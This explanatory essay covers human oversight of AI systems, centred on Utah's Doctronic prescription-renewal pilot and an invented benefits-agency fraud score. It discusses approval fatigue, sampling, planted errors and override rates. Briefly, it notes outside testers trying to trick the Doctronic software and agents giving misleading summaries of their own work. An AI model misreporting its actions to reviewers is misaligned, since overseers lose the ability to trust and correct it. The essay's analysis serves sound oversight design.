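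Many of the 65 disagreements may have been harmless. Reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects how cautious individual physicians are. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements a minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also said that outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible vulnerabilities.

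Agreement between the software and the physicians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians relied on information the software had gathered. If the woman's blood pressure has fallen too low and she does not mention feeling dizzy, both may approve the lisinopril. The samples are also small. If none of n patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1.2% for 250 patients and 0.24% for the full 1,250.

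Doctronic says that in a study of 500 urgent-care cases, its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinicians' in only 81% of cases. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

### Physicians' objections and the case from access

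The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing each decision, which answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later ones.

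Other critics doubt that software can gather the information a renewal requires. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, who worries about an AI judging whether a headache or a rash comes from the drug. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that Doctronic's system cannot take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, sees serious risks in renewals without a physician's input.

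The state justifies AI renewals by pointing to problems with current care. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation.

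This is a good argument against comparing Doctronic with an ideal doctor, but it doesn't show that the pilot helps. People stop taking medicine for many reasons besides an expired prescription, and the state said in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The memorandum also concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term treatment.

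Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not her kidney function or last blood pressure reading. The office considered requiring patients to either give access to their full health records or attend a free video appointment before renewal. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they decline, partly because the list of drugs eligible for renewal already leaves out those for which records matter most. That reason is not wholly convincing, because the office notes in the same memorandum that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both are on the list.

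### What the malpractice insurance settles

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system, company officials told Medical Economics (2026). The policy makes it more likely that an injured patient could be paid, which is important because Doctronic is a young company that charges $4 per renewal. The patient would still need a valid claim, since liability insurance normally pays only if the insured party is legally liable, and it is unsettled how a court would judge whether software had acted with reasonable care.

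Doctronic's terms of service could have undermined the insurance policy. According to the memorandum, they ruled out liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. If a court had enforced them, Doctronic, and therefore its insurer, would have owed very little. The state proposed deleting the first two provisions for renewals and waiving the cap. Its later slides for the medical board list changes to the terms that clarify liability.

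The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic. It also requires Doctronic to indemnify the state office and the licensing division against losses, so these agencies have less to lose financially if the experiment goes wrong. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford calls the contract murky on Doctronic's accountability for patients' injuries.

The state has also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. Without this protection, she could become a moral crumple zone, held responsible for decisions she never saw. The waiver probably would not excuse a physician who reviews a renewal and carelessly approves it, because she is then more than the named prescriber. Ordinary malpractice rules also still apply to her.

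Much of the clinician's responsibility ends when that review ends. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) define a diagnostic system as autonomous when its output can lead to clinical action without mandatory human review. They argue that accountability then becomes unclear, because it usually belongs to whoever made the decision. They write about sub-Saharan Africa, where patients may not know that an AI system assessed them. Utah has dealt with part of the problem by requiring disclosure and making one company responsible for running and monitoring the system.

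### Who controls a hospital's agents

Hospitals that buy AI agents from other companies have no such single party to turn to. An agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The "standoff" Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described in October concerns these agents. For now the health system is responsible for them, but Tanner notes that responsibility becomes less clear when an agent acts more independently and clinicians cannot tell why it made a decision.

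Control and liability are hard to separate. Suppose an agent starts cancelling the wrong follow-up appointments after its developer updates the model. The developer controlled the update, but the hospital let the agent cancel appointments without anyone's approval. If the hospital is liable, it will want advance notice of updates, full logs and its own way to switch the agent off, and a developer that shares the liability will want a say in what the hospital allows the agent to do.

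Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic's insurance might be a sign that technology companies will accept some of it. One policy is weak evidence. Doctronic provides the service to patients itself, so it needs malpractice cover more than a developer that sells a general model to hospitals. Two Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, so the state may soon have better examples.

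### Why approving every step gets harder

A hospital could try to keep control of an AI agent by having someone approve everything it does, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this wears the approver down. She has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and judge whether the next step is safe, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. After many routine requests she develops "approval fatigue" and stops looking closely. Reading the agent's summary of its own work is not enough, because the summary may be misleading.

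The number of steps does damage even if her attention holds. Let e be the share of steps that are wrong, d the share of wrong steps that she catches and n the number of steps. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets past her is

1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

With e at 1% and d at 80%, the chance is 0.2% for a single step and 9.5% for 50 steps. If fatigue lowers d to 50%, it rises to 22% for 50 steps. At 30 seconds each, those approvals would also take 25 minutes, which may be longer than the task would have taken her without the agent. (The figures are invented, and in practice one early mistake can cause several later ones.)

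Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers' skills to fade. They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers, so it cannot show how quickly a physician would tire or lose skill. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen.

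One of their remedies is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work before someone reviews it. Doctronic's first phase resembles this, since the physician makes one decision about a renewal rather than a dozen about the label, the interactions and each answer. That saves effort, but she could miss a misread label if she sees only a summary and can't open the photograph.

### Approval, sampling, scope limits and handover

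The pilot combines four ways of controlling the software, and an override is a different act under each.

| Control | What an override means | When it takes effect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | A physician refuses to send the renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it | Facts the software did not collect, and lapses by a tired reviewer |
| Sampling | A physician contacts the patient or pharmacy, and the company corrects the fault | Often after the patient has taken the drug | Most individual mistakes |
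| Limits on scope | The state or company removes a drug or an action from the system | Before any later request | Mistakes on drugs that remain |
| Handover rules | A physician decides the case instead of the software | Before the pharmacy receives it | Hard cases that look easy to the software |

Sampling is much better at finding repeated faults than single ones. Suppose an update makes the software overlook a drug interaction in 20 renewals in one month. A random 10% sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has a 64% chance. If the fault affects only one patient, the chances fall to 10% and 5%. The reviewer still has to notice the mistake, and renewals for patients outside the sample are overridden only if someone searches the logs for them.

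Limits on scope are the most reliable of the four for drugs where a mistake could be fatal, because they do not depend on anyone's attention. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). But limits can loosen, and Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

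Handover rules save clinicians the most time, but they rely on the software to detect cases it cannot handle, and by the physicians' standard it missed a quarter of them. Fixed triggers reduce this reliance. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the state proposed asking about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned procedures, and sending the case to a physician if any answer was "yes". It also proposed a 30-day initial supply and a physician visit at about day 90, which would protect a patient who answered the questions wrongly.

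Utah has changed the arrangement for a newer pilot, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. This is an improvement, because a company's own physicians may find it awkward to report disagreements that delay its expansion.

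Even an independent physician who agrees with nine recommendations in ten can easily slip into agreeing with the tenth. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Doctronic could add invented requests with a dangerous interaction or a wrong dose to the physicians' queue, and cancel any they approved before it reached a pharmacy. If physicians missed many, the 91% agreement rate would be a poor reason to let the software send renewals before anyone had checked them.

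## A deployer's plan for working overrides

Planted errors can reveal that reviewers have stopped looking closely, but someone has to plant them, read the results and have the power to act on them. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for assigning these jobs before an organisation starts using a system. The group of 20 includes researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and the framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

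Under this definition, oversight involves more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The organisation must deliberately choose overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

### Layers and levels

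The framework separates the task from its oversight. The task layer is the work, including the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer includes the people who supervise that work and their own tools and rules.

Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight usually needs at least three levels. Real-time overseers check single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, and can have the system retrained or change how staff use it. Compliance overseers enforce the law and the contract. At every level, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see the effect. They pass problems they cannot solve to another level.

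The template has a field for each of these elements. Completing it requires people who do the work every day as well as people who understand the software and the law.

### The template for a benefits agency

Suppose a city agency pays housing benefit to 40,000 households and buys a fraud score from a software company. Each month the software compares every claim with tax and bank records and rates the risk of undeclared income from 0 to 100. It flags about 1,200 claims that score 70 or more, and recommends suspending payment while investigators look into them. A caseworker accepts or rejects each flag. (The agency and its figures are invented.)

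For the task layer, the agency would write down its aim of finding undeclared income without stopping payments to people who reported theirs correctly. It would also list known weaknesses, such as unreliable scores for people whose wages change from week to week. The main risk is that a family loses its benefit by mistake and cannot pay the rent.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
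| Overseer | Caseworker | Data analyst, with senior caseworkers | Compliance officer |
| What they monitor | Each flagged claim and the records behind it | Audits, and flags by group of claimants | Complaints, appeals and the vendor's conduct |
| Sign of trouble | The records do not support the flag | Four or more of 70 audited agreements are wrong | Several appeals succeed for the same reason |
| What they can do | Reject the flag or escalate the case | Raise the threshold or suspend the score | Suspend the score, or order back payments |
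| When they act | Before any payment stops | Monthly, and after each software update | Quarterly, and after a serious complaint |

In the table, the analyst and the compliance officer can both suspend the score, so each may wait for the other to do it. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they filled in the template for a hiring system with two designated overseers. The agency could solve this by requiring the analyst to suspend the score within two working days of a bad audit and the compliance officer to check that she did.

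A completed template can still be vague. In the hiring example, overseers decide whether to intervene based on their training, duties and discretion, which gives them very little guidance. The example also lists limited time as a risk but doesn't specify how many minutes a hiring manager has for each applicant. An agency that wants a usable plan has to add numbers and deadlines.

### What to secure in the contract

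The agency can do little about a faulty score if the vendor holds all the records. It should secure access to logs and documentation, as well as notice of updates, while other vendors are still competing for the contract.

For each claim, the log should record the score, the input data, the software version, the threshold and the caseworker's decision. Suppose a claimant appeals in November against a suspension in March. Without the log, the agency could rerun her claim only on the current version, which might give a different score. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short in this case, but longer storage increases the privacy risk. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a training framework for engineers and reviewers, uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability while creating privacy risks. These logs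 would contain bank records, so the agency should limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

The documentation should state what the vendor trained the score to predict, such as proven fraud, honest overpayment or past investigations. A score that predicts past investigations will partly reproduce the agency's past choices about whom to investigate. The documentation should also state whom the vendor tested the score on and where it performs badly.

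The vendor should give 30 days' notice of any update and let the agency run the old and new versions on the same month's claims. If the new version flagged 1,900 claims instead of 1,200, caseworkers would have 700 more to review each month. The agency needs the right to keep the old version until it has hired more caseworkers or raised the threshold for flagging claims.

### Authority, targets and escalation

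A caseworker should have written authority to reject any flag without a supervisor's approval. The same document should bar managers from counting rejections against her. If the agency wants reasons on file, it should require a sentence explaining every decision, because a form that appears only when she disagrees makes agreement the easier choice.

Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward accepting outputs quickly. Former naviHealth employees described a target that rewarded agreeing with the prediction. The benefits agency should not set either kind of target for individual caseworkers. It can still hold the whole team to a reasonable waiting time and judge individuals on the quality of their audited decisions.

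When a caseworker is unsure, she should be able to pass the claim to a senior colleague, who must answer within one working day. Payment continues in the meantime. This will cost the agency some money when the claim is fraudulent, but wrongly stopping payment could lead to a family's eviction, which is harder to reverse than an overpayment.

Someone senior must answer for the whole arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "tracing" for the requirement that a system's behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is responsible on paper but cannot understand or change the system does not meet this requirement. In the agency, the director who signs the contract should therefore see the audit results and control the staffing budget.

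### How many reviewers the agency needs

Let N be the number of cases a month, t the minutes each one takes and h the hours a month that one reviewer has for casework. The number of reviewers needed is

R = N·t / (60·h)

To estimate t, the agency could time experienced caseworkers on a batch of old claims with the score hidden. Suppose they average 30 minutes per claim. If a full-time caseworker has 150 paid hours a month and spends 50 on leave, training, meetings and other duties, h is 100.

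| Work | Cases a month | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 1,200 | 600 |
| Random claims, reviewed with the score hidden | 100 | 50 |
| Second reviews of earlier decisions | 120 | 60 |
| Planted test cases | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 1,440 | 720 |

The agency needs 7.2 reviewers, so it should hire eight. If one is ill for a month, the other seven have 700 hours and about 40 cases will wait. The agency should use the half-hour average to decide how many people to hire, but it should not limit reviewers to half an hour per case, because some claims take much longer.

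With only four reviewers, each case would get just under 17 minutes. The shortage might not show up as a backlog, because staff can keep up by reading less. If lowering the threshold to 60 doubled the number of flags, the work would take 1,320 hours and 14 reviewers. Whoever can change the threshold should have to show where the extra hours will come from.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

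The share of flags that caseworkers reject is the easiest figure to collect, but it is not very informative by itself, as four hypothetical months at the agency show. Here, a flag is wrong if the claimant had reported everything correctly.

| Situation | Wrong flags out of 1,200 | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate score, attentive staff | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4.2% | 20 |
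| Poor score, inattentive staff | 350 | 35 | 15 | 4.2% | 330 |
| Accurate score, distrustful staff | 50 | 40 | 230 | 22.5% | 240 |
| Poor score, attentive staff | 350 | 260 | 10 | 22.5% | 100 |

A team with an override rate of 4.2% could end up with 20 wrong decisions or 330. A manager who saw only the rate might praise the inattentive team for its efficiency or tell the attentive one to override the AI more often.

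*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that frequent overrides are not quality control, because people often override the wrong outputs. If an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it wants staff to reject many of its outputs, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

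### Audits and planted errors

The agency has to check agreements as well as overrides to tell the situations apart. Each month, senior caseworkers can review all of the roughly 50 overrides and a random 70 of the 1,150 agreements, without seeing the first caseworker's decision. On average, fewer than one of the 70 agreements would be wrong in the month with an accurate score and attentive staff, compared with about 19 with a poor score and inattentive staff.

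This is why the analyst's rule for suspending the score starts at four errors. The monthly audit of 70 agreements would find four or more errors in fewer than one month in 100 if 1% of agreements were wrong, but in more than nine months in ten if 10% were wrong. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is right, so the agency should also compare her conclusions with the results of completed investigations.

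The 100 random claims are included to find fraud that the score missed, which audits of flagged claims cannot do. Reviewing these claims with the score hidden also keeps caseworkers in practice. Green adds that agencies should check overrides for racial disparities. A monthly sample is too small for this, so the analyst would have to combine many months of decisions.

The planted cases are invented claims with a false flag, such as one caused by another person's wages. If caseworkers catch 48 of the 60 planted in a quarter, their detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Each caseworker would see only seven or eight, too few to judge her individually, so the results are better used to judge the workload and the training. This use also gives staff less reason to resent the tests.

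Planted cases are most useful once the system has become routine. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own social psychology research, which found that people relied more over time on systems that simply gave them an answer, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure. Good results from caseworkers' first fortnight in a pilot would not show whether they can.

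### Suspending the score

Formal authority to suspend the score is of little use if the agency cannot work without it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's ability to intervene from whether intervening is feasible in the circumstances. An analyst who is allowed to switch the score off may still hesitate if nobody knows how to choose claims for review the next morning.

The agency could not review all 40,000 monthly claims by hand, because at half an hour each they would take 20,000 hours. The 720 hours a month already planned would cover only 1,440 claims, or 3.6%. The fallback should therefore be a simple procedure that staff have already practised, such as checking claims where declared income differs from the tax record by more than a set amount, plus a random sample. This would probably miss some fraud that a good score would find, but for a few weeks it is usually better than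 continuing to suspend payments based on a score the agency no longer trusts.

When the deployer suspends the score, it should also search the logs for people the fault has already affected. If a bad update arrived on 3 June, switching the score off on 20 June does nothing for a family whose payment stopped on 5 June. The compliance officer should have authority to restore such payments without waiting for each family to appeal.

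### Which measures have evidence behind them

Much of this plan is based on reasoning and failures elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether people could use it. They did not measure whether organisations that complete it make fewer mistakes.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* offers some evidence about how people behave as overseers. The researchers ran workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had marked student work before. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt so responsible for possible errors that they would have finished the job in their free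 time.

In discussion afterwards, the participants wanted to know exactly what their role was and what the AI was good at. They also wanted to make a meaningful contribution and to talk to other overseers. Some preferred to focus on the answers where a mistake would matter most, such as those of students just below the pass mark. The benefits agency could likewise give claims from families close to eviction to its most experienced caseworkers.

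The agency should not adopt one workshop group's proposal that overseers ask the AI to reassess an answer instead of changing the mark themselves. The group wanted to stop overseers from slipping back into marking, but a caseworker who could only ask the software to reconsider would have no power to keep a payment going. The agency can avoid confusing the roles by having caseworkers decide claims and making the analyst responsible for the score's overall performance.

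The researchers drew twelve design considerations from their findings and acknowledge that others still need to test the effects of applying them. The workshops examined participants' experiences and needs, but did not establish how many marking errors different arrangements would catch. The participants were also new to the task, so their frustration may differ from that of someone who has done it for a year.

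Researchers have tested training more thoroughly. According to Green, it can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. He says that agencies already use written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides, and that researchers should evaluate these practices. The contract terms, escalation route and audit schedule above are recommendations. Some hardly need a trial, because a caseworker plainly cannot reject a flag without the authority to do so. Trials matter more for measures meant to improve attention or judgement, since people may respond to them unexpectedly.

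### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Even in a well-organised agency, caseworkers may be bad at overseeing algorithms. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence mostly contradicts.

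An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion also does not help much if people use it badly. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct about three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen had participants decide pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

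Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, overseers are typically expected to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which people unknowingly gave extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised. He also sees a problem that better training cannot remove. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

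Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences and is useless if it isn't allowed to.

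The promise can also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors blamed the technology's users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

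The same could happen at the benefits agency. If a newspaper reported wrongful suspensions, the director could truthfully reply that a caseworker had reviewed every flag. That would not show that the flags were any good or that caseworkers could recognise the bad ones.

### Evidence and public approval before use

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He would assume that human oversight is ineffective until the agency proved otherwise.

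The agency would first have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, his answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most of the decision, and too much human involvement may make the outcome worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that adding the algorithm helps.

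This test would probably change the agency's design. Comparing declared income with a tax record takes little discretion, but a caseworker needs a great deal to decide whether to stop a family's rent money during an investigation, because that decision depends on illness, children and the risk of eviction. The agency should therefore use even a trustworthy score only to choose which files a caseworker opens, not to recommend suspension.

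The agency would then need evidence that its staff make better decisions with the score. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with practitioners. Suppose eight caseworkers each decided 150 old claims whose outcomes the agency knew, half with the score and half without. At 30 minutes a claim, this would take 600 hours, as long as one month's flagged claims take. The experiment would probably detect a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 14%, but not a fall to 18%. The agency should include claims it had chosen at random to investigate, since those it investigated because they looked suspicious would not represent the rest.

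Green points to a 2018 ordinance on surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. City departments must publish a report on a technology's uses, impacts and governance. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. State and federal agencies could use the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

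If something went wrong later, the debate would begin with the decision to adopt the algorithm. Leaders who had introduced it without evidence that staff could oversee it would not be allowed to blame those staff. Green would not give staff complete immunity, but he would consider whether anyone could reasonably have done what the agency asked.

### Replies and later assessments

Green's reading of the evidence looks somewhat too pessimistic today. He treated the Allegheny call workers, who caught many wrong scores, as an exception. Since then, clinicians have done better with AI than without it in the knee scan study and the Swedish screening trial. He had allowed for such results, calling the possible improvement an open empirical question. But both studies involved medical tasks, and researchers tested people and software together, as he wants agencies to do. The results give no reason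 to assume that untested oversight of a fraud score would work.

*Nirvana AI Governance (2025)* supports part of his argument. It applies the economist Harold Demsetz's criticism of comparing a flawed arrangement with an ideal one. An unreliable algorithm does not by itself justify human oversight, because someone still has to show that adding a person improves the outcome, and too much intervention can backfire.

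The same criticism applies to public approval. Councillors may not understand error rates, and they could easily approve a fraud score that harms a small and unpopular group. Review also takes time, and if caseworkers make more mistakes alone than with a good score, a year's delay harms claimants too. These objections are stronger against the public vote than against the requirement for evidence, because journalists and claimants' lawyers could challenge the evidence even if the council did not read it closely. Private insurers and hospitals have no council to ask, but they could still run the experiment.

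Later assessments have not overturned Green's central worry. Gaube and colleagues cite him in warning that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. Spatola uses the term "procedural theater" for review that is too thin to work. He welcomes new rules for public agencies in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, but fears policymakers will assume that a person who is present is exercising judgement. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age (2026)* adds that an institution can fail to oversee even a well-designed system that it fully understands, if the institution's structure does not suit the task.

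The law has moved only part of the way towards Green's proposal. When he wrote, he found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use. The EU AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but this involves neither an experiment showing that the oversight works nor a public vote.

Gaube and colleagues do not say what an organisation should do when effective oversight is impossible. Green argues that it should not use the algorithm. The benefits agency could apply this principle through its trial with old claims. If caseworkers decided no better with the score than without it, the agency should not buy the score, however carefully it had planned the overrides.
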